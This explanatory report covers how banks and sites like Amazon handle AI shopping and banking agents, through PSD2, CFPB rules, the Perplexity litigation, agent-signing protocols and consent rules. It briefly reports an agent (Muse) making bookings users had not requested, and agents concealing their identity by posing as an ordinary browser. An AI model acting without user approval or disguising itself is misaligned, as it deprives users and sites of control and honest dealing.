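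Meta offers more protection than the early scrapers, few of which asked the customer before each step. But its checks run on Meta's computers, so a bank that receives a login cannot see them. Meta is also developing a protocol for agents to identify themselves to companies. This would address part of the banks' complaint, but a bank could not use it to check whether Sentinel had worked.

The employees' complaints are a reason not to rely on Meta's checks alone. If Muse made a booking that its user had not requested, either it did not ask first or the user misunderstood the question. In either case, a bank has good reason to want a limit that it can enforce itself. But blocking every login is a crude limit, because it stops an agent from downloading last year's tax form as well as from emptying an account.

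## May a bank refuse a third party its customer has chosen, or charge it?

In the European Union, a bank usually may do neither, because PSD2 gives licensed third parties access without a contract and, for basic access, without a fee. The 2024 American rule was similar for account data, but while it is on hold, banks and aggregators negotiate access and price. Most other websites have no duty to let in software that a customer has sent.

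### What counts as a good reason to refuse

PSD2 lets a bank refuse a particular third party only if it has objective, documented reasons to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access, so it can't refuse an app for helping customers move their savings elsewhere. The bank can cut off a compromised app at once, but it must tell the customer why, beforehand if possible, and report the refusal to its national authority immediately. The authority assesses the case and can step in. Once the reasons no longer apply, the bank must restore access.

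The American rule applied much the same idea to data. It barred banks from charging either the customer or the third party. A bank could refuse a third party because of risk, but the refusal had to relate directly to a specific risk the bank knew of, such as the firm's weak data security. The bank also had to apply its policy consistently. It could also refuse a firm that offered no evidence of adequate security or did not publish basic details such as its legal name.

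In both systems the bank has to justify a refusal, so a small or unpopular app can get access without the bank's goodwill. But neither system requires a bank to accept software that logs in as the customer. Even if the American rule had been in force in October 2026, JPMorgan and Citi could have blocked agents that used passwords, as long as they provided the data through an API.

Critics of the American rule thought it gave banks too little room to protect customers. The opinion article *Your bank data are being stolen* (Marchand, 2026) argued that making banks share data with aggregators increased the risk of identity theft. The risk is real, because every extra copy of someone's data is another that can be stolen. However, the rule let banks refuse firms with poor security, and a customer whose app can't use an API may hand over a password instead, which exposes more.

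### What American banks did without a rule

In late 2015, customers of several large banks, including JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, temporarily could not update their accounts in budgeting apps such as Mint. The banks cited security and the load on their servers. In 2019 PNC, a large regional bank, tightened security, and many customers could no longer link their accounts to the payment app Venmo through Plaid. PNC suggested Zelle, a competing service that it partly owned. PNC may have had a good security reason, but it did not have to prove this to anyone before cutting off access.

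In July 2025 JPMorgan tried charging instead, sending aggregators a price list for data they had been getting free. The bank argued that it had paid to build the API and that aggregators overused it. According to an internal memo reported by CNBC, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and customers had prompted only 13% of them. The other 87% may still have been useful, since budgeting apps refresh balances in the background.

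In September Plaid signed a new agreement with JPMorgan that included fees. By November JPMorgan also had agreements with the aggregators Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, and the four accounted for more than 95% of third-party requests for its data. The prices are confidential, though JPMorgan reportedly accepted less than it had first asked. So the fees did not end access, but the bank's size gave it bargaining power, because an aggregator can hardly sell its service to apps if it can't reach the customers of the largest American bank.

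The way a bank charges may matter as much as the amount. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per request, a budgeting app that refreshes an account four times a day would pay $1.46 a year, while an AI agent that checks it every five minutes would pay about $105. Such a fee would discourage pointless requests, but Meta could absorb it much more easily than a start-up with a free app. A flat yearly fee for each customer would be easier to predict, but it would give nobody a reason to make fewer requests.

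### The lawsuit and the second rule

The CFPB's rule would have banned JPMorgan's fees. On the day the agency issued it, the Kentucky bank Forcht and two banking trade groups sued. They argued that Congress had given consumers, not commercial third parties, a right to the consumers' own data, and that the CFPB had no authority to make banks provide access for free.

In May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, joined the banks in asking the court to strike down its own rule. A trade group of financial technology firms intervened to defend it. In July, weeks after JPMorgan's price list became public, the agency said it would write a new rule instead. The court has barred it from enforcing the old one in the meantime.

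The agency then asked for comments on fees, including whether banks should be able to recover their costs and whether to cap what they charge. By 5 August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing a proposal (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). Five days later, PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reported that the agency was moving ahead with lifting the ban on fees. The proposal was still unpublished in mid-August. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology firms to sue, depending on how the proposal handled fees.

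Lifting the ban could let banks recover only the cost of answering requests, which would deal with JPMorgan's complaint about the load on its systems. Or it could let them charge whatever they can get, including for the business they expect to lose to the third party. A high enough fee would then have the same effect as a refusal, and the bank would not have to name any risk.

### Could an AI agent be the customer's "representative"?

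The CFPB is also reconsidering who may ask for the data. The statute gives the right to a "consumer", which it defines as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Under the 2024 rule's broad reading of this definition, a third party qualified if it was providing something the customer had asked for, told the customer what data it would collect, promised to limit its use of the data and obtained the customer's express consent.

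The banks that sued read the definition more narrowly. They argue that a representative must have a legal duty to put the customer's interests first, because agents and trustees generally have such a duty to the people they act for. The CFPB took the same position in court in 2025. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it would make the right of little practical use, because few budgeting apps accept such a duty.

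The industry's use of the word "agent" doesn't make an AI agent one in this legal sense, because software can't owe anyone a duty or be held responsible for breaking it. The company that provides the AI agent is a better candidate. Under the 2024 rule, Meta could have qualified as the provider of Muse, just as the maker of a budgeting app could have. Under the narrower reading, Meta would have to put the user's interests before its own, which would be difficult for a company that depends on advertising revenue. A financial adviser who already owes clients that duty and uses an AI agent for some of the work would qualify more easily.

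Some agents have no provider in this sense. A customer who runs open-source software on a laptop is arguably making the request personally and needs no representative. But the 2024 rule separated the consumer interface from the third-party interface, and it did not clearly provide for a consumer who wants to use the third-party one.

Even the broadest definition would not settle the dispute of October 2026, because Section 1033 gives a right to information and would not oblige a bank to let anyone's agent pay a bill or dispute a charge. PSD2 covers payments as well as data, but it too leaves out most of the other things a customer can do on a bank's website.

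### The price of idle deposits

Banks also have a strong commercial reason to keep agents out. Apollo, an investment firm, estimates that three big American banks hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year. Most people leave cash in such accounts because moving it is a nuisance. An agent could move whatever its user doesn't need that week into an account that pays interest, and move it back before the rent is due.

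The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Customers need some of that money for bills, many would never let software move it, and customers have long been able to move it themselves. If agents led banks to pay interest on a tenth of the money, the cost would be nearer $5 billion. Even a fraction of the full amount would matter to a bank.

The security reasons can still be true even though this motive is large, since a bank often can't tell an agent using a customer's password from a thief. But fear of fraud and fear of losing deposits both lead a bank to let agents look at accounts but not move money, so outsiders can't tell from the policy alone which fear is behind it.

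Transfers between a customer's own accounts at different banks would be a better test. Once a bank has checked that both accounts belong to the same person, such a transfer carries much less risk of fraud than a payment to a stranger, but the bank still loses the deposit. If a bank lets an identified agent pay the electricity company but not move spare cash to the customer's savings account at a rival, security is probably not the main reason. In Britain, the competition authority required the nine largest banks to support these transfers, known as sweeping, through variable recurring payments and without charge.

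### Websites with no duty to admit anyone

Outside banking, American companies have tried to keep out unwanted software with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and a company can sue over a violation that costs it at least $5,000 within a year. When software enters an account with the user's permission, a court has to decide whether that permission is enough to make the access authorised.

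Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc. was the leading case. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and during a 2008 promotion it caused messages to go out to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

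In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. The court compared the situation to that of a man who has a friend's permission, and the friend's key, to open a safe deposit box. If he arrives with a shotgun, the bank can still throw him out, because he needs permission from the bank as well as from the friend.

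The court treated Power's conduct before the letter more leniently, since Power could reasonably have thought then that the users' consent was enough. It also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. On this reasoning, a bank could have used the law against a scraper only after telling it to stop.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that in November 2024, before Comet came out, Perplexity had placed customers' orders through a small number of its own Amazon accounts, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity had agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store unless the companies reached an agreement.

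When Comet began shopping on its site anyway, Amazon asked Perplexity to make the Assistant identify itself. Browsers send websites a short label, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity did not use a label that identified the Assistant, and Amazon accused it of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, according to Customer Experience Dive. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

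On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court followed Power Ventures and reasoned that the users' permission made no difference because Amazon had not authorised the access.

The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) turned on how the software works:

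1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges took this point from the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others. The CFAA punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon, they did not have to decide whose permission it needed.

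Amazon had relied on Power Ventures, but the judges replied that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook. They were also wary because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, its users might be guilty of helping. Amazon's evidence of harm did not impress them either. Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the risks he described, according to Perplexity, and none of his examples involved Amazon's own site.

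Commentators who had disliked the district court's decision welcomed the appeals court's. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the earlier ruling "shockingly poor". EFF thought the appeals court was right on both the law and the technology. But the appeals judges deliberately kept their decision narrow. They did not address claims outside these two statutes and left open whether a company with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site.

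That reservation could matter for Muse, which runs on a virtual computer and keeps working after its user has closed the app. If Meta's machines contact a website directly, Meta looks more like Power Ventures than Perplexity did. A bank that told Meta not to access its website might have a better case under the CFAA than Amazon had, though no court has decided this.

### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place. The ruling allows Perplexity to shop on Amazon for its users, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) describes it, only in the sense that no court order forbids it. The decision does not require Amazon to give the Assistant access.

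Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on 20 September. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions the users had agreed to. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' credentials and bypassed the personalised parts of the store's pages.

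The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law and accused the company of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The accusation is unproven, but the August ruling depended on the facts the judges had at the time, so new facts could change the result.

The judges themselves had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Contract law also has limits, because terms are easiest to enforce against the customers who accepted them, and few shops want to sue their customers. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would generally have to show that the company had accepted the terms itself or had wrongly led users to break them.

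These terms are also the main reason a user's permission may not bind a website. A user can't give an agent more rights than the user has. If the contract allows only the customer to log in, the customer has no right to send someone else. A law such as PSD2 changes this by giving customers a right to use a third party even if the bank's terms forbid it.

Banks that block AI agents may soon face similar legal challenges. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect the growing use of agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

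### Should people have a right to be represented by an agent?

Perplexity argues for such a right because an assistant works for the shopper, unlike a shop's website. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the company said that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements and sponsored results than about making shopping easier. Perplexity gains from this argument, but Amazon's objection that agents bypass its personalised pages lends it some support. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025. If every service can exclude outside agents, people may end up with assistants that belong to the companies they deal with.

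Power of attorney law is a precedent for making businesses deal with someone's chosen representative. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted in some form, a bank that receives a properly certified power of attorney generally has to accept it within days or have a recognised reason for refusing. But a power of attorney names a person whom a court can hold responsible, so the comparison would hold for an AI agent only if a court could hold a company or person responsible for what the agent does.

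Amazon argues that taking part should be voluntary. It says that delivery apps respect a restaurant's decision not to be listed, and that travel agencies respect the same decision by an airline. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service, which placed orders through Perplexity's own accounts. It fits Comet less well, because Comet users are already Amazon customers and shop through their own accounts.

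Cost is a better objection to a general right of access. PSD2 gave licensed firms, supervised by national authorities, access to banks that could afford to build interfaces. Nobody licenses shopping agents, and a small shop has no staff to assess them. A website funded by advertising would also have to serve software that doesn't view advertisements. The website could charge for access, but someone would have to decide what charge is fair, and the United States has not managed to do that even for banks.

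The need for a right also varies. A shopper whose agent can't use Amazon can send it to another shop, but a bank customer can't get last year's transactions from another bank, and moving an account takes far more effort than switching shops. The case for a duty to admit agents is therefore much stronger for banks, and perhaps for insurers or health services that hold records people need, than for the web in general. As in open banking, such a duty could still let a service refuse an agent over a specific risk, provided it said what the risk was.

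A right of access would also give makers of AI agents less reason to hide that their products are agents. The label that Amazon wanted from Comet would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. As long as a service can refuse any agent for any reason, an agent that identifies itself is easier to block than one that passes for a person, so its maker has good reason not to label it.

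## How does a bank know who is calling?

In European open banking, a third party has good reason to identify itself, because a bank must give access to a licensed firm but can turn away software that doesn't prove which firm it belongs to. The bank relies on a chain of checks that starts with a regulator and ends with a digital certificate, so it doesn't have to judge the firm itself.

### From licence to certificate

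In the EU, the chain works like this:

1. The firm applies to its national regulator and describes its business, security and managers. A firm that only reads accounts needs professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee. A firm that starts payments needs the same cover and at least €50,000 in capital.
2. The regulator enters the firm in a public register, along with the services it may provide. The EBA combines the national registers into one for the whole EU.
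3. The firm gets a certificate from an approved issuer, which checks the register first. The certificate contains the firm's name, its authorisation number, its regulator and its permitted roles.
4. When the firm's software connects to a bank, it presents the certificate. It also proves that it holds the matching private key, a secret number that only the firm should have.
5. If the firm breaks the rules, the regulator can withdraw its permission. The issuer then revokes the certificate, and banks that check its status refuse the connection.

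The roles in the certificate let a bank enforce the licence automatically. If a firm that may only read accounts asks for a payment, the bank can reject the request without further checks. The bank also needs the customer's access token, because the certificate identifies the firm but doesn't show that a particular customer has agreed.

The UK has kept much the same chain since leaving the EU. Open Banking Limited also runs a directory, which lists the firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has authorised and issues certificates to them. A new app can join the directory once instead of proving its status to each bank.

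Brexit tested the last step of the chain. British firms lost their EU permissions at the end of 2020, and the EBA called on issuers to revoke the firms' certificates. British apps would then have lost access to British accounts, so the FCA had to change its rules to let British banks accept other certificates. Regulators could therefore shut out a whole country's firms on a set date, but doing so nearly cut off customers in Britain who had nothing to do with the firms' loss of EU permissions.

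### Weak links

Getting a licence takes time and money. A European regulator has three months to decide on a complete application, and preparing the application can take much longer. Insurance has been a particular problem. In 2023 the European Commission acknowledged that new firms had trouble getting cover before they had a licence, and proposed letting them hold €50,000 in capital at that stage instead.

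Many small apps avoid the expense by working under another firm's licence. In the UK, an app can register as the "agent" (a legal term unrelated to AI) of an authorised firm, which is then responsible for what the app does. But the bank sees the authorised firm's certificate, so it may not know which app the customer is using.

It also means that trouble at one firm can stop many apps from working. In June 2020 the FCA froze the British arm of Wirecard, a German payments company that had just filed for insolvency. For several days, customers of apps such as Pockit, which relied on Wirecard for their cards and accounts, could not access their money. An outage at a budgeting app would do less harm because the app doesn't hold customers' money, but budgeting apps depend on a shared firm in the same way.

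The registers can also be out of date. National authorities send changes to the EBA's register in daily batches or enter them by hand. An issuer has up to 24 hours to revoke a certificate after a request, and it may not know it should until the regulator tells it. A firm that lost its permission in the morning might still have a working certificate that evening. There seem to be no public figures on how often banks have admitted such firms, so this weakness may be more theoretical than the other two.

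### Australia accredits, American banks vet

Australia also has a public authority decide which firms can receive data. The competition regulator, the ACCC, accredits them, checks their security and insurance, and keeps the register. Banks are expected to refresh their copies of the register every few minutes, so those copies are less likely to be out of date than in Europe. The full security audit proved too expensive for many small firms, so since 2021 an unaccredited firm has been able to act as the representative of an accredited one, a compromise Britain also reached.

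The United States has no such licence. Banks and aggregators review third parties themselves and write security requirements into contracts. JPMorgan deals mostly with four aggregators, so those aggregators do much of the checking of individual apps. Akoya, a data-sharing network partly owned by large banks, for example, reviews the security of every firm that receives data through it, according to its paper *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026).

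Private review can start without a new law and can adapt quickly. But an app may have to pass several reviews, each with its own questions, and its developer has no regulator to appeal to if a bank-owned network rejects the app.

Akoya wants to extend its system to AI agents. The agents' operators would register, pass the same review as other third parties and remain responsible for data they pass on, including to the company that supplies the AI model. Akoya sells this service, so it would benefit from the proposal. The proposal is also the easiest to adopt in the United States, where budgeting apps already go through the same process.

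### How an agent could sign its requests

Several groups have proposed ways for agents to identify themselves to websites and APIs. Like open banking certificates, these proposals use digital signatures. The sender signs a message with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

| Method | What the caller signs | Who holds the key | What the site learns |
|---|---|---|---|
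| Open banking certificate | A proof, at each connection, that it holds the key | The licensed firm | The firm, its regulator and its permitted roles |
| Web Bot Auth | At least the site's domain and a time limit | Usually the agent's provider | The web address that published the key |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A request to a particular shop | An agent provider that Visa has approved | That the agent is in Visa's programme and is there to shop |
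| Personal Agent Protocol ("Poppy") | A request to start a session, and a fresh proof with later requests | The agent's provider | Which agent is calling and, after sign-in, for which customer |

Web Bot Auth is the most general of these. It would replace the user-agent string, the label Amazon wanted Comet to send, which any software can copy. Under the scheme described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the agent's provider publishes its public key at a web address and includes that address in each signed request. The site fetches the key, checks the signature and can then limit, admit or block whoever uses that address.

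*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests and that Google signs some of its own. Google still advises sites to rely mainly on older checks, such as network addresses. Amazon runs a service on which other companies build agents, and it signs those agents' browser traffic with the service's own key. A site can therefore tell that an agent runs on Amazon's service but not which company built it, much as a British bank may see only the authorised firm behind an app. Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for its customers.

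The minimum signature would be too weak for a bank. It covers only the domain and a time limit, so anyone who captures it, such as a company that relays the traffic, could attach it to a different request to the same site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare, which checks them for many websites, suggests about a minute. An agent can also sign the page address and the type of request. To protect the request's contents, which would normally include a payment's amount and recipient, it has to add a digital fingerprint of those contents and sign that too. A bank could require all of this, but the draft standard does not.

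A valid signature also proves less than a certificate. Meunier and Major write that a signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If sites block a provider's address, the provider can also set up another. Meunier and Major designed the system for honest software that wants sites to recognise it. A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let an agent publish a card describing its identity and purpose. But the agent's provider writes the card, whereas an open banking register contains information that a regulator has checked.

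The two systems also differ in who can revoke an identity. A European regulator can have a firm's certificate revoked against the firm's will. Under Web Bot Auth, only the provider can remove its key from the address, and sites that have stored a copy may keep accepting it until they refresh. If the provider doesn't remove the key, each site has to find out about a bad agent and block it itself.

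Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa and Cloudflare announced in October 2025, is built on the same technical foundation as Web Bot Auth but adds vetting. Visa approves the agents that take part, and a shop can check that a signature comes from one of them. The agent can also send information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer. Visa's approval works somewhat like a licence, but Visa earns money from card payments and has no public duty to admit an agent that would pay by bank transfer instead.

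### Poppy

The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, is the standard Meta was developing when the banks began blocking Muse. Meta and Sierra announced it on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 in mid-November. It goes further than Web Bot Auth by connecting the agent to a particular customer.

A company publishes a file on its website that lists how agents can sign in and what they can use. The agent starts a session with a signed request, before the company knows who the customer is. If the task requires an account, the customer usually signs in on the company's own page and chooses what the agent may do, as in open banking. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for an early draft of the protocol. In that draft, the agent signs a fresh proof for each request, so a stolen token is of little use without the agent's key. Each company also receives a different ID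 for the same user, so it can't use the ID to follow that person elsewhere.

According to the Personal Agent Protocol's official site, a session can include web pages as well as APIs. The agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the company can apply the customer's permissions to each page. That would help with the many things a customer can do on a bank's website but not through its API. Companies may also let an agent sign in with the customer's password, in which case they at least know that an agent is using it.

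Muse now looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026). The main early adopter in banking is Mercury, an American financial technology company. 葉 (2026) reports in *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* that agents can check balances and start payments there, subject to the account's approval rules. On 17 November, however, Mercury and three shops on Shopify's platform were still publishing version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use.

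Poppy leaves each company to decide which agents to admit. A large bank can investigate Meta, but not thousands of small providers, which was one of Dimon's objections to outside agents. Poppy could work with a public register or a private one such as Visa's. According to *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), from poppy.md, an independent site that tracks the protocol, a business may end up checking both Visa's signature and Poppy's permissions. Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Shopify and Stripe already back both systems.

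### Which model is running, and did the user want this?

These methods identify a firm, a key or a customer, but not the AI model behind a request. If Meta replaced the model behind Muse, Muse's requests would still carry the same signature. Open banking has a similar gap, since a certificate doesn't show which version of an app is running. The gap matters less there because a budgeting app does much the same thing after an update, while a new model may handle the same instruction quite differently.

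*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes more detailed identifiers, with a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up safety certifications, past incidents or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most worthwhile where a system could do a lot of harm, such as in financial transactions. A bank could then block one faulty session without blocking everyone who uses Muse.

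The bank would still have to trust whoever supplied the information. Special hardware can prove which software a server is running, but even a bank that knew the exact model would not know how it behaves. Licensing offers a more practical check. Under PSD2, a firm must tell its regulator when the information in its application changes. A regulator could treat a new model as such a change and ask for test results before the agent moves money. Because providers replace models often, this would be slow and expensive, and it probably isn't worth doing for agents that only read account data.

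Identification can't show whether the user wanted a particular action either. If Muse had signed the booking that Meta's employees complained about, the signature would have been valid. In the October draft that Charles describes, the company proposes an exact action, the person approves it and the agent confirms. But signed approvals were still planned when version 1.0 came out, so a company may have to rely on the agent's claim that its user approved.

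Agents that do not identify themselves remain a problem too. A bank can close its API to any caller without a certificate, but it has to keep its website open to people, who have none. Meunier and Major note that an unsigned request does not show whether a person or a machine sent it. A second login step may not distinguish them either because, as Akoya points out, an agent that can read the customer's email or text messages may be able to enter the code.

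In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) therefore advises organisations to check signatures where they exist and to limit risky actions whoever appears to be taking them. He suggests spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. This is sound advice for banks, which already do some of it to stop fraud. It would also protect customers from a licensed agent that goes wrong.

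### Agents with no firm behind them

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, one that its developer lets anyone copy and run, and has it manage the household bills from a home computer. No company operates this agent, so there is no obvious firm to license.

The model's developer is a poor candidate to hold the licence. It may not know that the user exists, can't see what the agent does and can't switch it off. Requiring a licence would mostly discourage developers from releasing models, and copies already on people's computers would keep working. The user is also a poor candidate, because open banking licences are for firms that provide a service to others, and nobody needs one to use their own account. But without a licence the user can't get a certificate, so the agent has to use the bank's login page.

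A licensed firm could connect home agents to banks under its own certificate. Nordigen, an aggregator that the payments company GoCardless later bought, offered hobbyists something similar by letting them link their own accounts to open-source budgeting programs such as Firefly III. The arrangement worked technically, but it depended on a licensed firm being willing to offer it, and GoCardless stopped accepting new users in 2025. Few firms will want to take responsibility for payments made by software they have never seen.

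*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026), a proposal separate from Poppy, instead has the user sign a mandate for the agent, without a central registry or trusted third party. The mandate could show a bank that its customer had sent the agent, if the bank had already linked the customer's key to the account. It would not show that the agent was competent, and only the customer would be answerable for the agent.

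German banks have offered something close to this for more than twenty years. Customers can use an interface now called FinTS to connect software on their own computers to their accounts, to read them and make payments, without going through a licensed third party. They normally confirm payments with a one-time code. Since 2019 the software has also had to send a registered product number. That number is easy to copy, so it identifies the program about as reliably as a user-agent string does.

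Banks could improve on FinTS by letting customers register a key for their own agent, much as they register a new phone. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to one person, because websites could use them to track people. A separate key for each bank would largely avoid this problem, since the bank already knows its customer. At first, the bank could let the agent only read account data and make small transfers between the customer's own accounts, and ask the customer to confirm anything else on a device the agent does not control.

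## What exactly does the customer agree to?

A bank can identify a caller from a certificate or a registered key, but it can't tell from either what the customer wants the caller to do. A customer who shares a password has in effect allowed everything. Open banking replaces this with permission for one named third party to access chosen accounts and types of data, for a stated purpose and a limited time.

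### What an American customer would sign

The 2024 CFPB rule, now on hold, spells out such a permission in detail. Under its text in eCFR's *Authorized Third Parties*, part of the US government's online collection of regulations, an app has to show the customer a disclosure and get a signature before it collects any data. The disclosure must be separate from other material and contain:

- the names of the app and of the bank that holds the data
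- the name of any aggregator involved and what it does
- a brief description of the product the customer asked for
- the categories of data the app will collect
- how long it will collect them
- how the customer can withdraw permission
- the app's promise to meet its obligations under the rule.

The list doesn't include individual accounts, which the customer usually picks on the bank's own screen.

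The customer must also be able to recognise the names. In Britain, *Improving Customer Journeys*, from OBIE (now Open Banking Limited), warned that customers may be put off when a bank shows a third party's legal name instead of its brand. Someone who had signed up for Mint, for example, might have refused a request from Intuit, its owner.

Under the rule, the app must stop collecting data after one year unless the customer signs a new authorisation before then. It may keep using the data it already has only as far as is still reasonably necessary to provide the service the customer requested.

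### What the app may do with the data

The rule also limits what the app does with the data. The app may collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needs to provide the product the customer requested. Targeted advertising, selling the data and cross-selling (offering the customer other products) do not count as part of any other product. A budgeting app could use transactions to sort spending, prevent fraud or improve its categories, but not to advertise loans. An app that passes the data to another company must bind that company to the same limits by contract.

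The European directive PSD2 similarly forbids an account information service from using the data for anything except the service the customer explicitly requested.

These limits work best when the product is narrow. It is fairly clear which data a budgeting app needs, but almost any data could be useful to an assistant designed to help with someone's finances. Pharmacy purchases, for instance, might help it recommend health insurance. The American rule also allows uses that are reasonably necessary to improve the product. Meta could argue that this covers training Muse's AI model on customers' transactions, though the argument would be weaker if the same model also ran Meta's other products.

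A separate permission for each task would make the limit more useful. An agent that looks for forgotten subscriptions needs several months of transactions, but not account numbers or payment access. However, a customer who uses an agent for ten tasks would see ten disclosures.

British guidance also lets a third party collect data no more than four times a day when the customer isn't actively viewing or refreshing it, unless the bank agrees to more and the customer consents. An agent that checked an account every five minutes would reach that limit in 15 minutes.

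### Proving that the customer approved

In the EU and the UK, a bank generally has to apply strong customer authentication before it gives access to an account or makes a payment. The customer proves their identity with two independent factors of different kinds: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which contains PSD2's technical standards, requires the two factors to produce a code that works only once and the bank to end a login after five minutes without activity.

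For online payments, the standards tie the code to one amount and one payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking:

1. The bank makes sure the customer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The customer approves the payment with two factors, which produces a code for that amount and that payee.
3. The bank checks that the payment matches the code.
4. If anyone has changed the amount or the payee, the code is invalid.

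Suppose a customer approves a payment of €180 to a plumber, and malicious software on their computer replaces the plumber's account number with a thief's. The code no longer matches the payment details, so the bank rejects the payment. The rule does not protect the customer if the thief sends a fake invoice and the customer approves the payment.

Dynamic linking is awkward when nobody knows the final price in advance, as with some travel bookings. According to The Payments Association's *Let’s talk about Strong Customer Authentication*, the FCA proposed letting the final price exceed the approved one by 20% without a new check. A customer who approved £200 could then have paid up to £240.

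The European standards also let banks skip the check for some payments. These include payments to someone on the customer's list of trusted payees, later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and online payments of up to €30, within limits on their number or total. Banks may also skip it for transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank. This exemption doesn't cover transfers to the customer's savings account at another bank, so an agent that moved spare cash there would need the customer's approval each time, unless the customer had listed the account as trusted and the bank chose to skip the check.

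### Why customers had to renew every 90 days

PSD2 required strong customer authentication every time customers viewed their accounts online, even through an app. A budgeting app could not have updated its figures overnight unless the user was awake to authenticate. The EBA therefore created an exemption when it drafted the technical standards in 2016. An app could read balances and recent transactions without a new authentication if the customer had completed one with the bank in the last 90 days.

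So the 90-day renewal began as a relaxation of the law. The FCA also saw it as a reminder to customers to reconsider whether they still wanted to share their data.

The exemption was optional for banks. According to the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2022), some banks asked for a new check every 90 days, some more often, and some every time the account was accessed. Even at the 90-day interval, a customer who linked accounts at four banks to one app had to renew access about sixteen times a year, often on different dates.

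Many customers did not renew. OBIE's *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication* reports that one third party lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days. At that rate, the firm would lose 43% of its original customers over four renewals, or about a year. The renewals also broke around 30% of the firm's customer connections, a problem screen scraping did not have.

Aggregators reported higher losses. *Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access* (Wilson, 2022) reported that many businesses lost more than half of the customers they asked to renew. Wilson worked for TrueLayer, an aggregator that benefits from easier access, and did not say how the figure was calculated. The FCA, which had no such interest, declined to quantify the benefits of changing the rule, explaining in its *Regulator Assessment* (2021) that it knew of no data from which to predict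 the effect on customer losses.

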